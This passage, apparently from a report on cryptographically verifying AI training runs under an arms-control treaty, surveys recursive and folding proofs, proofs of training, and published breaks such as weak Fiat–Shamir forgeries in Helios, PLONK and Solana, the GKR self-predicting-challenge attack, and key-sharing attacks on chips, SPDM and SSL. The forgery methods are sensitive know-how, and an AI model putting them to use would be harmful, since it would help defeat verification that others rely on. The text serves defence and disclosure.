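State B needs only $c_0$, $c_{1000}$, the number of segments and the last proof, which is no larger than the others. The joins between segments must still be checked, but this now happens inside the program that State A proves. That program must carry $c_0$ forward, count the segments, and check that each one starts where the last ended. If a programmer omits one of these steps, State B can't make up for it by comparing commitments, because it never sees the intermediate ones.

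The program must also contain the verifier, so every proof takes more computation. Lee and Seo write in *On the Security of Nova Recursive Proof System* that the older approach is considered impractical because it needs a special cycle of elliptic curves that support pairings. The approach also requires the same trusted setup as the proofs it uses.

### Folding two claims into one

Nova, a system published in 2022, avoids checking a full proof at each step by *folding*, which merges two unproved claims into one. Suppose the training program consists of multiplications $ab = c$. Nova uses the looser form

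$$ab = uc + e ,$$

where a new claim has $u = 1$ and $e = 0$. To fold two such claims, State A first calculates and commits to the cross term

$$t = a_1b_2 + a_2b_1 - u_1c_2 - u_2c_1 .$$

State A then receives a random number $r$ and forms $a = a_1 + ra_2$, with $b$, $c$ and $u$ combined in the same way, and $e = e_1 + rt + r^2e_2$. If both original claims are true, multiplying out the brackets shows that the new one is true too. If either is false, the new claim holds for at most two values of $r$, because the error is a quadratic in $r$ whose coefficients State A fixed before receiving $r$.

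The verifier can do its part using only the commitments. With a scheme like Pedersen's, adding $r$ times the second commitment to the first gives a commitment to the combined number. Nova puts this small calculation inside the program for each step and uses a hash to choose $r$. State A keeps one running claim throughout training and proves it at the end. A false segment in the first week makes the running claim false, but State B finds out only when it asks for a proof of that claim.

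### How depth affects the security proof

The last proof in a recursive chain shows that State A knows an accepted proof of the first 999 segments. This is weaker than showing that those segments are correct, because accepted proofs of false statements exist, even though they are hard to find. To argue that the chain is secure, cryptographers therefore use an extractor to recover the earlier proof from State A's program. They then treat the extractor as a new prover, extract the proof before that, and continue back to the first segment.

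Lee and Seo explain that each extractor in Nova's original proof takes more than twice as long as the one for the next segment in the chain. The running time grows by a factor of a million after 20 layers and $2^{128}$ after 128. At that point, the argument would only show that a forger could be turned into an attack that would take too long to run. The proof therefore covers only chains whose length grows with the logarithm of the security level. A blockchain that added one layer per block at Ethereum's pace would need about 6,000 layers a day. State A could keep the chain shallow by proving segments separately and then merging the proofs in pairs. Merging 1,000 segments this way takes ten layers, which multiplies the running time by about a thousand.

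No known attack on Nova exploits a long chain. To show that the gap in the proof still matters, Lee and Seo constructed a variant called Ephemeral-Nova, which is secure for short chains and forgeable for long ones. It uses a running number that starts at $Y_0 = 1$ and follows the rule

$$Y_{n+1} = Y_n^{2\alpha} A_n \pmod q , \qquad q = 2^k\alpha + 1 .$$

If every $A_n$ is 1, $Y$ stays at 1. Any other value changes $Y$ immediately, but repeated powers eventually erase the change. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $k = 4$, $q$ is 17. If $A_0 = 3$ and all later factors are 1, $Y$ goes through 3, 9, 13 and 16 and then returns to 1. With $k$ at 128 or more, a short chain would end before $Y$ returned to 1. Nobody would add such a trigger to a real system by accident, but a proof that covers only short chains can't rule out less obvious effects of the same kind.

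Lee and Seo also proved that Nova itself is secure for chains of any polynomial length. Their proof assumes, as Groth16's security proof does, that attackers can build group elements only by combining ones they already have. It also relies on a new assumption about the hash function.

*Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a straight-line extractor, which reads the hidden data from a record of the prover's hash queries. This extractor never restarts the prover, so its running time doesn't multiply at each layer. Chiesa, Guan and colleagues found that recursion then loses essentially no security compared with a single proof. The result helps justify the parameters engineers choose for recursive STARKs, but the paper describes its implications for deployed systems as heuristic.

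The remaining difficulty is the hash, which security proofs usually treat as a random function. A recursive proof has to include the verifier's hash calculations in its own program, so the random function must be replaced with one that has actual code. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner, in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, point out that this replacement is heuristic. Maller, Mohnblatt and Zapico (2025), in *IVC in the Open-and-sign Random Oracle Model*, list it as one of the two theoretical obstacles to proving these systems secure, along with growing extraction time. The concern became more practical in 2025, when an attack on GKR-based proofs, which chain many sumchecks, used a program that computes the proof system's own hash.

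There are ways to avoid the heuristic. Chiesa and Tromer proposed in 2010 that a signature card or trusted service sign the inputs and random numbers that the proofs use, but the two states would then also have to trust the card or service. Goldwasser and Kalai cite chained proofs for deterministic computations that rely only on Learning with Errors, a standard lattice problem. Engineers have so far preferred systems like Nova because they are much faster.

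### An unchecked link between two curves

The original Nova paper described the scheme with one elliptic curve. But calculations on a curve's points use a different number system from the one that proofs built on that curve handle efficiently. Nova's programmers therefore used a pair of curves, each suited to checking the other's calculations, and kept a running claim on each. Only the code described this version, and nobody had proved it secure.

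*Revisiting the Nova Proof System on a Cycle of Curves* (Nguyen, Boneh and Setty, 2023) showed that Nova's code did not properly link the two halves. The paper describes a false proof, made in 116 milliseconds, that the verifier accepted as evidence of $2^{75}$ rounds of MinRoot, a function designed to be slow to compute. Actually computing those rounds would take more than a million years at a billion rounds per second.

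They repaired the code and proved the new version secure, and it was also more efficient. The folding method had worked as intended, and a longer key or another repetition would not have stopped the forgery. State B would therefore need a security proof of the system State A actually runs, including every connection the programmers added for speed.

### Answers from outside the program

A training step may depend on answers from outside the program, such as a human rating or a database lookup. State A can then prove that it computed every step correctly and still lie about one of those answers. Goldwasser and Kalai point out that if one false answer can change the result, a verifier that checks only some of the answers may miss it.

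One of their remedies applies to computations in which a false result requires many false answers. If at least 10% of the answers must be false, a random sample of 100 misses all the false ones at most about once in 38,000 tries. In a non-interactive proof, the sample must stay hidden from State A, so State B has to hold a private verification key. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that short public parameters and a deterministic public verifier can't achieve the same thing with so few questions. A bilateral treaty could use a private key, but other states could not check the proofs without it.

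Their other remedy is to have whoever supplies an answer sign it together with the question. Anyone can then check the chain without contacting the source, even if the result depends on a single answer. For human ratings, the signed question should also identify the training run. Otherwise, State A could reuse an answer from another run, as the treacherous lieutenant reused an order. A signature doesn't make the answer true, and if State A employs the raters, it can tell them what to sign.

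Proof length may also be a problem. In their constructions for general computations, it grows with the memory the program uses, and a training program's memory includes all its weights. Goldwasser and Kalai remove this dependence for deterministic programs with short signed answers.

### Proofs of actual training

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, an early system that chained proofs over a whole training run. After each training step, the prover commits to the new model and attaches a recursive proof that covers every step so far. For the largest model tested, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, each step took 15 minutes to prove, so proving a million steps would take more than 28 years. The proof was 1.63 megabytes regardless of the run's length, and checking it took 130 milliseconds.

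More recent systems work with larger models, mainly by proving less. VeriLoRA proves single steps of light fine-tuning, and VFT also chains such proofs. VeriDP proves that each step clipped the gradients (the updates computed from individual examples) and added the declared amount of random noise, which limits what the model reveals about any one example. Xia and colleagues warn that the overheads of such systems are not directly comparable, because the systems use different hardware, security levels and input lengths.

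| System | Largest reported model | Proving cost | What the proof connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | Each committed model to the whole run before it |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step | One update to committed data and weights |
| VFT | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | The final model to a public starting model, a program and a dataset |
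| VeriDP | 11.2 million | 0.34–8.5 seconds per example | Each step to its privacy rules |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds per test input | A finished checkpoint to its score |

zkLLMPoT proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chose. Its cost doesn't depend on the length of training, because it proves nothing about the steps that produced the checkpoint. That could help State B check a claim about a model's performance, but it would be no use for compute accounting.

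*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (VFT; Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what State B needs. VFT folds the proofs of individual steps into one for each pass through the data, then into one for the whole run. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. A million steps at the reported speed would take between six months and a year on a machine with two to four processors. The prover also commits to a manifest of data sources, licences and preprocessing. A verifiable sampler then selects the batches, either in a public order that others can replay or in a private one that hides which examples each batch contains.

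Akgül and colleagues also replace ordinary floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point numbers and approximate some functions, which makes the model 2 to 3% worse on a standard measure of text prediction. If State A trained on its chips in the usual way and used the simplified arithmetic only for the proofs, the two calculations would produce different weights, and the proofs would describe a run that the chips never performed. State A would have to train with the arithmetic that the proofs cover, or the states would need to agree on how much difference to allow.

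A public sampler could help prevent State A from reusing last year's run. State B would send a random number at the start of the 60 days, and the proof would require the sampler to order the data using that number. State A's old checkpoints came from a different order, so their proofs would no longer pass, and State A would have to repeat the training after receiving the number. It could still repeat the training on undeclared chips, leaving the declared ones free for the forbidden model.

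## Documented breaks of non-interactive proofs

The Nova forgery exploited a gap between a published scheme and the code that implemented it. Most documented breaks of non-interactive proofs exploited a similar gap. In many of them, programmers applying the Fiat–Shamir transform had left part of the transcript out of the hash that supplies the challenges.

### Choosing the statement last

The mistake is easiest to see in a Schnorr proof, in which State A shows that it knows the number $x$ that satisfies $X = xG$ for a published $X$. As in a Schnorr signature, State A sends $R = rG$, receives a challenge $c$ and returns $s = r + cx$. The proof passes if $sG = R + cX$.

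Without a live verifier, State A calculates the challenge itself. Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi (2012), in *How Not to Prove Yourself*, distinguished two ways of doing this that earlier papers had not clearly separated:

$$\text{weak: } c = H(R), \qquad \text{strong: } c = H(X, R).$$

The weak form leaves out the statement, $X$. This does no harm if State A had to publish $X$ before starting the proof. But if State A can still choose $X$, it can work backwards. It picks any $R$ and any $s$, computes $c = H(R)$, and sets

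$$X = \frac{1}{c}\,(sG - R),$$

where $1/c$ is the inverse of $c$ modulo the size of the group. Now $cX = sG - R$, so the check passes. State A doesn't know $x$, because anyone who did could calculate $s - cx$ and so find the discrete logarithm of $R$, an element that State A picked arbitrarily. The strong form prevents this because every change to $X$ also changes $c$.

The forged $X$ looks random, and State A has no control over it. The forgery could still be useful, because a commitment to a checkpoint also looks random. If a proof system let State A solve for a commitment in this way, State B would not notice the forgery until it asked State A to open the commitment.

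### Elections with valid proofs and false results

Bernhard and colleagues found the weak form in Helios, a voting system that a Belgian university had used to elect its president and the International Association for Cryptologic Research had used to elect its board. Voters encrypt their votes with a public key $X = xG$, and anyone can add the encrypted votes together. The sum is a pair $(R, S)$ with $R = rG$ and $S = mG + rX$, where $m$ is the number of votes for a candidate and $r$ is the sum of the voters' random numbers. The trustees, who hold $x$, publish $T = xR$. Subtracting $T$ from $S$ leaves $mG$, and $m$ is small enough to find by trial.

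The trustees must also prove that $T$ is correct. They pick a random $a$, compute $A = aG$ and $B = aR$, and answer the challenge with $f = a + cx$. Anyone can then check that

$$fG = A + cX \quad\text{and}\quad fR = B + cT .$$

Helios computed the challenge as $c = H(A, B)$, which left out $R$ and $T$. A dishonest trustee could therefore set $B = bG$ for an unrelated number $b$, compute $c$ and $f$, and solve the second equation for $T$. Both checks would pass, but the decrypted total would be meaningless, and nobody could tell who had sabotaged it.

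The trustees could even choose the result. Suppose the true total is 40 votes and they want to announce 60. They prepare $A$, $B$, $c$ and $f$ in advance. During the election they eavesdrop on the random numbers that voters' computers use, and they control one voter, who waits until last. That voter casts a valid ballot containing zero votes, with a random number that brings the overall sum to

$$r = \frac{b + c\,(40 - 60)}{a} .$$

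The proof they prepared in advance now passes verification for a total of 60. This attack requires eavesdropping on every voter, which Bernhard and colleagues admit is demanding, but one would expect such eavesdropping to compromise only voters' privacy. Other attacks required less; for example, colluding administrators could cast a single ballot containing any number of votes for one candidate.

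The repair adds the statement to the hash and rejects repeated ballots. Bernhard and colleagues proved that including the statement makes three-message proofs of this type simulation-extractable, if the hash behaves like a random function. Four years later, Chang-Fong and Essex (2016), in *Security Analysis of Helios*, reported that Helios still had flaws that allowed arbitrary results with accepted proofs, and the designers fixed those too.

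*How not to prove your election outcome* (Haines, Lewis, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) reported attacks on the Swiss voting system. Later papers cite it, along with the Helios attacks, as an example of the damage an incorrect Fiat–Shamir transform can do.

### A survey of 75 implementations

In April 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits named this kind of flaw "Frozen Heart" in *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK*. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) then surveyed open-source implementations of modern proof systems and found 36 that used the weak form of Fiat-Shamir, affecting 12 proof systems. A later talk, *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (2024), gives the number of implementations surveyed as more than 75, so a little under half had the flaw.

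The attack on PLONK shows why a longer statement gives a forger more freedom. PLONK's verifier checks one equation, and the public inputs $P_1, \dots, P_k$ enter it only through the sum

$$P_1L_1 + P_2L_2 + \dots + P_kL_k ,$$

where the challenges determine the multipliers $L_i$. If the hash omits the public inputs, a forger can fill the rest of the proof with arbitrary values and calculate what this sum must equal. It can then choose all the public inputs except one, and solve for the last. In the training example, State A could choose the program, the dates and the chip numbers, and let a commitment absorb the difference.

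A forger could have done much the same on Dusk, a blockchain for private payments that used PLONK. Each payment includes a random-looking number that stops anyone from spending the same coin twice. Dao and colleagues showed that an attacker could create a coin worth a trillion units and solve for that number. They disclosed the flaw four days before Dusk launched its test network in March 2022, and the developers deployed a repair about three weeks after the launch. Incognito, another affected blockchain, had launched in November 2019 and was already carrying real payments. Its developers deployed a repair in May 2023, six days after learning of the problem.

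Some programmers had copied a mistake from the original papers. Dao and colleagues found errors in the published descriptions of both PLONK and Bulletproofs. The Bulletproofs paper had described the Fiat–Shamir transform incorrectly since 2018 and was corrected only after the Trail of Bits disclosure. Many other papers mention only that the transform can make the protocol non-interactive and leave the details to the reader. Dao and colleagues wrote a tool, Decree, that requires a programmer to list the hash inputs in advance and raises an error if a listed input is missing. It can't detect an input that the programmer left off the list.

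### A verifier that hashed the statement

Hashing the whole statement is still not enough if the hash omits one of the prover's later messages. In September 2023, auditors from the security firm OpenZeppelin found this flaw in a PLONK verifier that the blockchain Linea was about to release. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov) explains how a prover could use the flaw to forge a proof of any statement.

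PLONK's verifier has to check claims about polynomials at two points, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The prover sends one group element for each point, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and the verifier can calculate two others, $F_1$ and $F_2$, from the rest of the proof. To save time, the verifier uses a last challenge $u$ to combine the two checks into one. It calculates

$$A = W_1 + uW_2, \qquad B = F_1 + uF_2 + z_1W_1 + uz_2W_2 ,$$

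and uses a pairing to test whether $B = \tau A$, where $\tau$ is the secret from the trusted setup. Linea's verifier computed $u$ without hashing $W_1$ and $W_2$. A forger could therefore take a valid pair $A$ and $B$ from an honest proof of something else, compute $u$, and solve two linear equations for $W_1$ and $W_2$. With $u = 2$, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 3$, the equations would be

$$W_1 + 2W_2 = A, \qquad W_1 + 6W_2 = B - F_1 - 2F_2 .$$

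Subtracting the first from the second gives $W_2$. The forger never needs to know $\tau$.

Ciobotaru and colleagues warn that programmers may assume a challenge like $u$ needs less care because only the verifier uses it. The maintainers of gnark, the affected software, published a critical security warning in October 2023 and corrected the order of the steps.

### Six systems whose layers relied on each other

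OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes the same kind of omission in six systems, most of which prove that an ordinary computer program ran correctly. State A might want such a system so that it doesn't have to rewrite its training software as equations.

| System | What the hash left out | What a forger had to solve | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed totals for its sumchecks | A few linear equations | October 2025 |
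| Nexus | Each component's total of table lookups | A few linear equations | October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | The program's inputs, outputs and memory | Equations with the unknowns in denominators | October 2025 |
| Binius64 | The program's inputs and outputs | One linear equation over hundreds of bits | December 2025 |
| Expander | The public input | Linear equations | January 2026 |
| Ceno | Results of memory reads and writes | A quadratic equation | March 2026 |

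OtterSec set up two of the flawed systems as a public challenge in which contestants had to prove they knew a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, although none exists.

Each of these systems has layers, such as one that translates the program into equations and another that handles polynomial commitments. OtterSec found that the programmers of each layer often assumed another layer would hash a value, so none did. Each layer could faithfully implement a sound interactive protocol, in which the order of the messages fixes every value before the challenge arrives. Hashing also takes time, which encourages programmers to omit values when that seems safe.

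Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch the omission. Tests usually run an honest prover, whose proofs pass either way, and random changes to a proof almost never produce the exact value that solves the forger's equation. One precaution is to write the software so that reading any value from a proof automatically adds it to the hash. Binius64 largely worked like this, but its verifier received the program's inputs and outputs separately from the proof, so they were never added to the hash.

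### Solana's two repairs

The blockchain Solana offers confidential transfers, in which zero-knowledge proofs show that encrypted amounts add up. On 16 April 2025, a researcher using the name LonelySloth reported that its proof-checking program left parts of a proof out of the hash. An attacker could have created unlimited tokens or emptied any confidential account. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025), engineers found a similar problem elsewhere in the code while distributing the repair, and wrote a second repair. Operators holding more than two-thirds of the voting power had installed both repairs by the evening of 18 April.

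Auditors had examined the program before this, and three security firms reviewed the repairs, but on 10 June a zkSecurity researcher reported another omission in it. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that the omission affected an OR proof, which shows that at least one of two statements is true without revealing which. An attacker who forged one could bypass the check on transfer fees and create or destroy tokens. This time the developers switched off confidential transfers on 11 June and disabled the whole proof-checking program on 19 June. The Solana Foundation knew of no exploit in either case, and hardly anyone was using confidential transfers yet.

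zkSecurity's audit, *Solana Confidential Transfers*, found a further weakness in how the parts fit together. A library, the proof-checking program and the token program shared the work of checking a transfer, so a developer who used the library alone would get proofs that did not properly constrain the fee and hashes that left out parts of the statement. A second audit, Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025), ran from 21 August to 23 September and found no flaws of high or medium severity. A treaty verifier that used Solana's library would need its own audit, because neither of these shows that the library is safe in a different system.

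### The random-oracle model

Even the security of a proof that hashes everything depends on an idealisation. Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform usually treat the hash as a *random oracle*, a function that returns a truly random output for each new input and the same output when an input is repeated. A forger can learn its values only by querying it. In this model, the transform provably preserves the soundness of many interactive protocols, except for the advantage a cheater gains by retrying in private.

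A real hash function is a short program that anyone can read and run, so it is not a random oracle. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash. Barak, and later Goldwasser and Kalai, constructed interactive protocols that become unsound under Fiat–Shamir with any real hash. But all these examples were designed to fail, so engineers could reasonably regard the problem as theoretical.

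Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found the same failure in a standard proof system that uses GKR, a protocol for computations arranged as layers of additions and multiplications. The prover commits to its private input, the *witness*, and claims an output. GKR then uses sumchecks to reduce the claim about the output to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input. The prover never commits to the values of the layers in between, which saves a great deal of work but also makes the attack possible.

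### A program that predicts its own challenge

Consider a program with two outputs, $y_0$ and $y_1$. The verifier doesn't check them separately. It treats them as two points on a straight line,

$$\hat y(t) = y_0 + (y_1 - y_0)\,t ,$$

and checks the line at one random place, $t = r$. Two different lines cross at most once, so a false output has almost no chance of passing if $r$ is random. With Fiat–Shamir, $r$ is a hash of the program's digest (a short fingerprint of its code), the claimed output and the commitment to the witness.

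Khovratovich and colleagues wrote a program that does the following:

1. It takes the witness $w$ and computes the commitment to it.
2. It hashes $w$, the claimed output $(0, 0)$ and this commitment. Call the result $\gamma$.
3. It outputs $(\gamma, \gamma - 1)$.

The two outputs always differ by one, so they can never both be 0. The cheating prover claims the output $(0, 0)$ anyway and uses the program's own digest as the witness. The program then hashes the same data as the verifier, so $\gamma = r$. If the hash is 7, for example, the true outputs are 7 and 6, and the line through them is $7 - t$. The verifier checks this line at $t = 7$, where it equals 0, as the false claim requires. From then on, the prover can follow the protocol honestly.

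Supplying the digest as data avoids circularity, since writing it into the program would change the program and therefore its digest. The attack would not work with a random oracle, because no program could contain one.

The first theorem in the paper states when this works. Let $d_{\text{comm}}$ and $d_h$ be the numbers of layers needed to compute the commitment and the hash. The non-interactive system is unsound if it accepts programs of depth

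$$d \ge d_{\text{comm}} + d_h + O(1) ,$$

where $O(1)$ is a small fixed number of extra layers. If the commitment took 200 layers and the hash 300, a system that accepted programs slightly deeper than 500 layers would be vulnerable. Changing the hash doesn't help unless the new one is too deep for the programs that the system accepts.

A verifier might refuse such an odd program, but the second theorem covers ordinary ones. It applies to any program $C$, of depth $d$ and with $\ell$ outputs, whose witness is at least as long as its digest. For any input and any false output, a cheat can write a program $C^*$ that computes the same function as $C$, and produce a proof of the false output that the verifier accepts. The depth of $C^*$ is $d + d_{\text{comm}} + O(d_h \log \ell)$.

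The attacker builds $C^*$ by adding a final step that returns the true output when it receives $(\gamma, \gamma - 1)$ and the false one when it receives $(0, 0)$. The program always supplies $(\gamma, \gamma - 1)$, so it always returns the true output. The prover falsely claims that the step received $(0, 0)$, and the program calculates $\gamma$ so that the next challenge falls at a point where the two cases agree.

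If State A writes the training program, it could prove a false result even if State B had run the program on any number of examples and found every result correct. To guard against this, State B would have to study the code or write it. It couldn't reject every program that computes the hash and the commitment, because recursive proofs routinely compute both.

### Possible defences and their limits

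Khovratovich and colleagues suggest making the hash too deep for the permitted programs to compute. Designers could choose a deeper hash, limit the depth of programs, or have the prover commit to some intermediate values. Nobody has shown that these measures make the system secure. Polyhedra, which makes Expander, added some of them after the researchers warned it about the attack. OtterSec later found that Expander's hash left out the public input, so a forger would not have needed the new attack.

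Banning programs that contain the hash would not be enough either. If a system accepts a general-purpose program that runs code supplied as private data, the prover could supply the attack that way. Khovratovich and colleagues proved that this works for sufficiently deep programs, although the depth makes it less practical.

The attack doesn't seem to apply when the program is simple and has a standard form, as in many lookup checks. It also relies on GKR provers not committing to the whole computation. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no similar attack on systems whose provers do, but they stress that such attacks may still exist. Some researchers have built proofs that rely on standard assumptions instead of a random oracle, but mainly for computations without a private witness. State A's weights are private, so those proofs would not cover its training run.

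A bilateral treaty could avoid the problem by keeping the proofs interactive. GKR with a live verifier is sound as long as the commitment is binding, and State B would send random challenges itself, so they wouldn't be computed from a hash that might omit an input. But the states would need a reliable connection throughout each proof, and a third state would have no reason to believe the record, since States A and B could have agreed on the challenges in advance.

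### Forgeries that leave no trace

None of the Fiat–Shamir flaws in these proof systems led to a known theft, but that is weak evidence that nobody exploited them. Dao and colleagues note that the forged proofs in their attacks look exactly like honest ones, so they can't tell whether anyone attacked Dusk before the repair. A zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's data, so an outsider can't check whether the prover really had it.

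Case reports also come from people who chose to publish, usually after a repair. They don't show how many flaws remain, or how many people have found one and kept quiet. The survey by Dao and colleagues does report how many implementations it checked, but it covered only open-source code, which outsiders can inspect, and looked for one known mistake. If State A's cryptographers found a flaw in State B's verifier, which they would have every reason to study, they would have no reason to report it.

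If State B discovered that a value had been left out of the hash, it would need new proofs of every affected segment. Rechecking the old proofs with corrected software would not work, because adding the missing value changes the challenges, so honest proofs would fail along with forged ones. State A could produce the new proofs only if it had kept the checkpoints and the training data.

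## Documented breaks between protocols or versions that share a key

Hashing every value prevents the forgeries against Helios and PLONK, but a protocol with no flaw of its own can still fail if another protocol uses the same key. *Protocol interactions and the chosen protocol attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1997) describes an attacker who deliberately designs a new protocol that is strong by itself but uses the target protocol's keys and helps to break the target. *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* (Canetti, Meadows and Syverson) states more generally that for any cryptographic protocol, someone can construct another that interacts with it insecurely, provided the two share some secret information.

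Suppose a bank carries out any payment order if Alice has signed its hash. An attacker persuades Alice to use the same key for a login system, in which a website sends her a random string and she signs it. The login system works well on its own, because nobody else can sign a new string. But the website can send her the hash of a payment order, which looks just as random, and give her signature to the bank.

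The result doesn't show how often such protocols turn up by accident. Kelsey told a mailing list in April 1997 that he had struggled to find a real case, but colleagues at a workshop then gave him several. *Re: chosen protocol attack* (Keromytis, 1997) quotes the message and compares the attack to one that, like Lowe's, interleaves runs of a single protocol.

Cremers (2006), in *Feasibility of multi-protocol attacks*, used a computer to search for attacks across 30 published protocols that were not designed to interfere with each other. Assuming that the protocols shared keys and ran in the same environment, he found that 23 were vulnerable to attacks that used messages from the others. This shows what can happen when people share keys between protocols, but the study did not measure how many people do so.

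### One chip key with three uses

In the training example, each chip might use one key for three kinds of statement. Suppose each statement is 64 bytes long and consists of two 32-byte values:

| Statement | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | State B's challenge | Hash of the loaded software |
| Log entry | Current root of the log | Hash of the new entry |
| Commitment opening | The commitment | Hash of the opened data |

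The chip measures its own software when it makes an attestation, and it checks that the data match the commitment when it makes an opening. But it signs a log entry with whatever values State A's computer supplies, because it has no connection to the log and can't check the root. This is harmless for the log, because its readers know that an entry may be false.

State A loads forbidden software and waits for State B's challenge. It then asks the chip to sign a log entry, giving the challenge as the "root" and the hash of the approved software as the "entry". The chip signs the 64 bytes, and State A sends the signed bytes to State B as an attestation. State B finds a fresh challenge, the hash of the approved software and a valid signature from a genuine chip. In the same way, State A can get a signed opening for data that the chip never compared with the commitment.

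State B can also cheat by sending the current log root as its challenge. The chip's genuine attestation then has the same form as a log entry, and State B could show it to a third state as evidence that the log had dropped one of State A's entries.

A session identifier would not prevent either attack, since State B's challenge already identifies the session and the forged attestation contains it. The remedy is domain separation. The chip puts a one-byte tag in front of each statement it signs, such as 1 for an attestation, 2 for a log entry and 3 for an opening, and State B rejects any attestation that doesn't start with 1. The chip must add the tag itself, because State A would otherwise ask for a log signature with the attestation tag. The tags must also be unambiguous. If they were words of different lengths, the tag "log" followed by data beginning with "book" would look the same as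 the tag "logbook".

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most modern PCs, works on this principle. Its *restricted* signing keys sign only data that the TPM has produced or hashed itself. Every attestation (a statement by the TPM about its own state) begins with a fixed four-byte value, followed by a code for the type of attestation. When outside software requests a signature on other data, the TPM hashes the data and checks whether the data begins with the fixed value. If it does, the TPM does not sign it. The TPM also does not sign a hash computed elsewhere, because it could be the hash of a false attestation.

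Another solution is *key separation*, which would give each chip three keys, one for each purpose. The chip can derive them all from one stored secret by hashing it with the name of each purpose. The manufacturer's certificates must then state what each key is for, or State A could present a chip's log key as its attestation key. Separate keys also limit the damage from a theft, because a stolen log key can't sign attestations, but they don't help if the thief gets the stored secret.

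Tags work only if everything that signs with the key uses them. A single old program that signs untagged data could sign 65 bytes that happen to start with 1. Canetti and colleagues argue more generally that even the strongest requirements on a protocol are not enough without restrictions on its environment. For a treaty, this means controlling every use of the chips' attestation keys, including uses by the manufacturer's ordinary customers that are unrelated to verification.

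### Two ways to start an SPDM session

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is an industry standard that lets a computer check the identity and firmware of a device inside it and open an encrypted session with that device. In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, Cremers, Dax and Naska used automated proof software to examine version 1.2 and found an attack that mixes two of the protocol's modes.

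In certificate mode, the computer and the device agree on a fresh session key, and the device can require the computer to prove its identity with a signature. In pre-shared-key mode, they already share a secret and derive the session key from it. The computer then needs no signature, because it can show that it knows the session key by calculating a short check value with it.

An attacker without a certificate or the shared secret can combine the two:

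1. The attacker starts a session in certificate mode and agrees on a session key with the device, which doesn't yet know who it is talking to.
2. The device asks for a signature, which the attacker can't produce.
3. The attacker instead sends the final message of pre-shared-key mode, with a check value calculated from the session key it has just agreed.
4. The device accepts the check value and opens the session.

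Each mode has a sensible final message, but the device didn't check that the final message matched the mode in which the session began. The modes share only the device's record of a half-open session, which was enough for the attack to work without a shared long-term key.

Cremers, Dax and Naska call the result a complete failure of authentication in pre-shared-key mode, and they carried out the attack on libspdm, the standard's sample implementation. According to NIST's *CVE-2023-31127 Detail*, the vulnerability affects devices that support both modes and require the computer to authenticate itself, and libspdm 2.3.1 fixes it. The computer's side of the protocol is not vulnerable.

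The two accounts differ on where the fault lay. NIST states that the SPDM specification does not contain the vulnerability, while Cremers, Dax and Naska report that the standard's developers added their fix to both the specification and the code. NIST also notes that the session hashes should not have matched, so the developers may have intended this check but not made it explicit enough in the standard.

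In a data centre, State A controls the wiring between computers and chips. If State B's inspection computer could reset a chip's usage counter through an SPDM session, State A could use this attack to pose as that computer and reset the counter. State A couldn't use the attack to forge the chip's signature.

Several AI chips use SPDM. ACM Queue describes how NVIDIA's H100 accelerator uses an SPDM session to connect securely to its driver and then produces a signed attestation report. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same process for Blackwell, the next generation. A verifier may also want to know how the accelerators are connected, so NVIDIA's switches and network adapters matter too. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support for the NVLink6 switch chip and the ConnectX-7, 8 and 9 adapters.

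AMD (2025) advertises DICE-based attestation for its MI350 accelerators. DICE is a standard for deriving a device's identity, and manufacturers can use it with or without SPDM. A chip that uses SPDM is vulnerable to the attack only if it also supports both modes, requires the computer to authenticate itself, and runs code with the missing check.

### An old version as a second protocol

A repaired protocol often runs alongside the version it replaced, and both use the same keys. One of the two attack patterns Cremers identified involves this kind of update.

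Suppose Alice and Bob have both installed Lowe's repair of Needham–Schroeder but still accept the original version from anyone who hasn't upgraded. The intruder tells Alice that he supports only the original. He then contacts Bob, posing as Alice and claiming to support only the original. Lowe's attack now works as it did before the repair. This is a *downgrade attack*, in which an intruder gets honest parties to use a weaker version than they could have used.

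Canetti and colleagues describe an early example in SSL, the predecessor of TLS, which protects most web traffic. SSL offered weak encryption for export and strong encryption for domestic use. An intruder broke the key of a weak session while it was still open, then started a strong session with the server using the same key. The server requested the client's signature on both the key and a challenge. The intruder forwarded this request to the client, which treated it as part of a reconnection to the weak session and signed. The signed data did not show whether the encryption was weak or strong, or whether the session was new.

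DROWN, which Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues published in 2016, attacks modern connections through SSL version 2, which dates from 1995. In an older way of starting a TLS connection, the browser encrypts a secret with the server's public RSA key. SSLv2 also uses an RSA key, but its export mode protects each session with only 40 secret bits. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker records about 1,000 TLS connections.
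2. It alters the encrypted secrets so that they resemble SSLv2 messages, and sends them to a server that has the same RSA key and still accepts SSLv2.
3. It tries all $2^{40}$ possible keys on the server's replies, which reveals a little about what the server decrypted.
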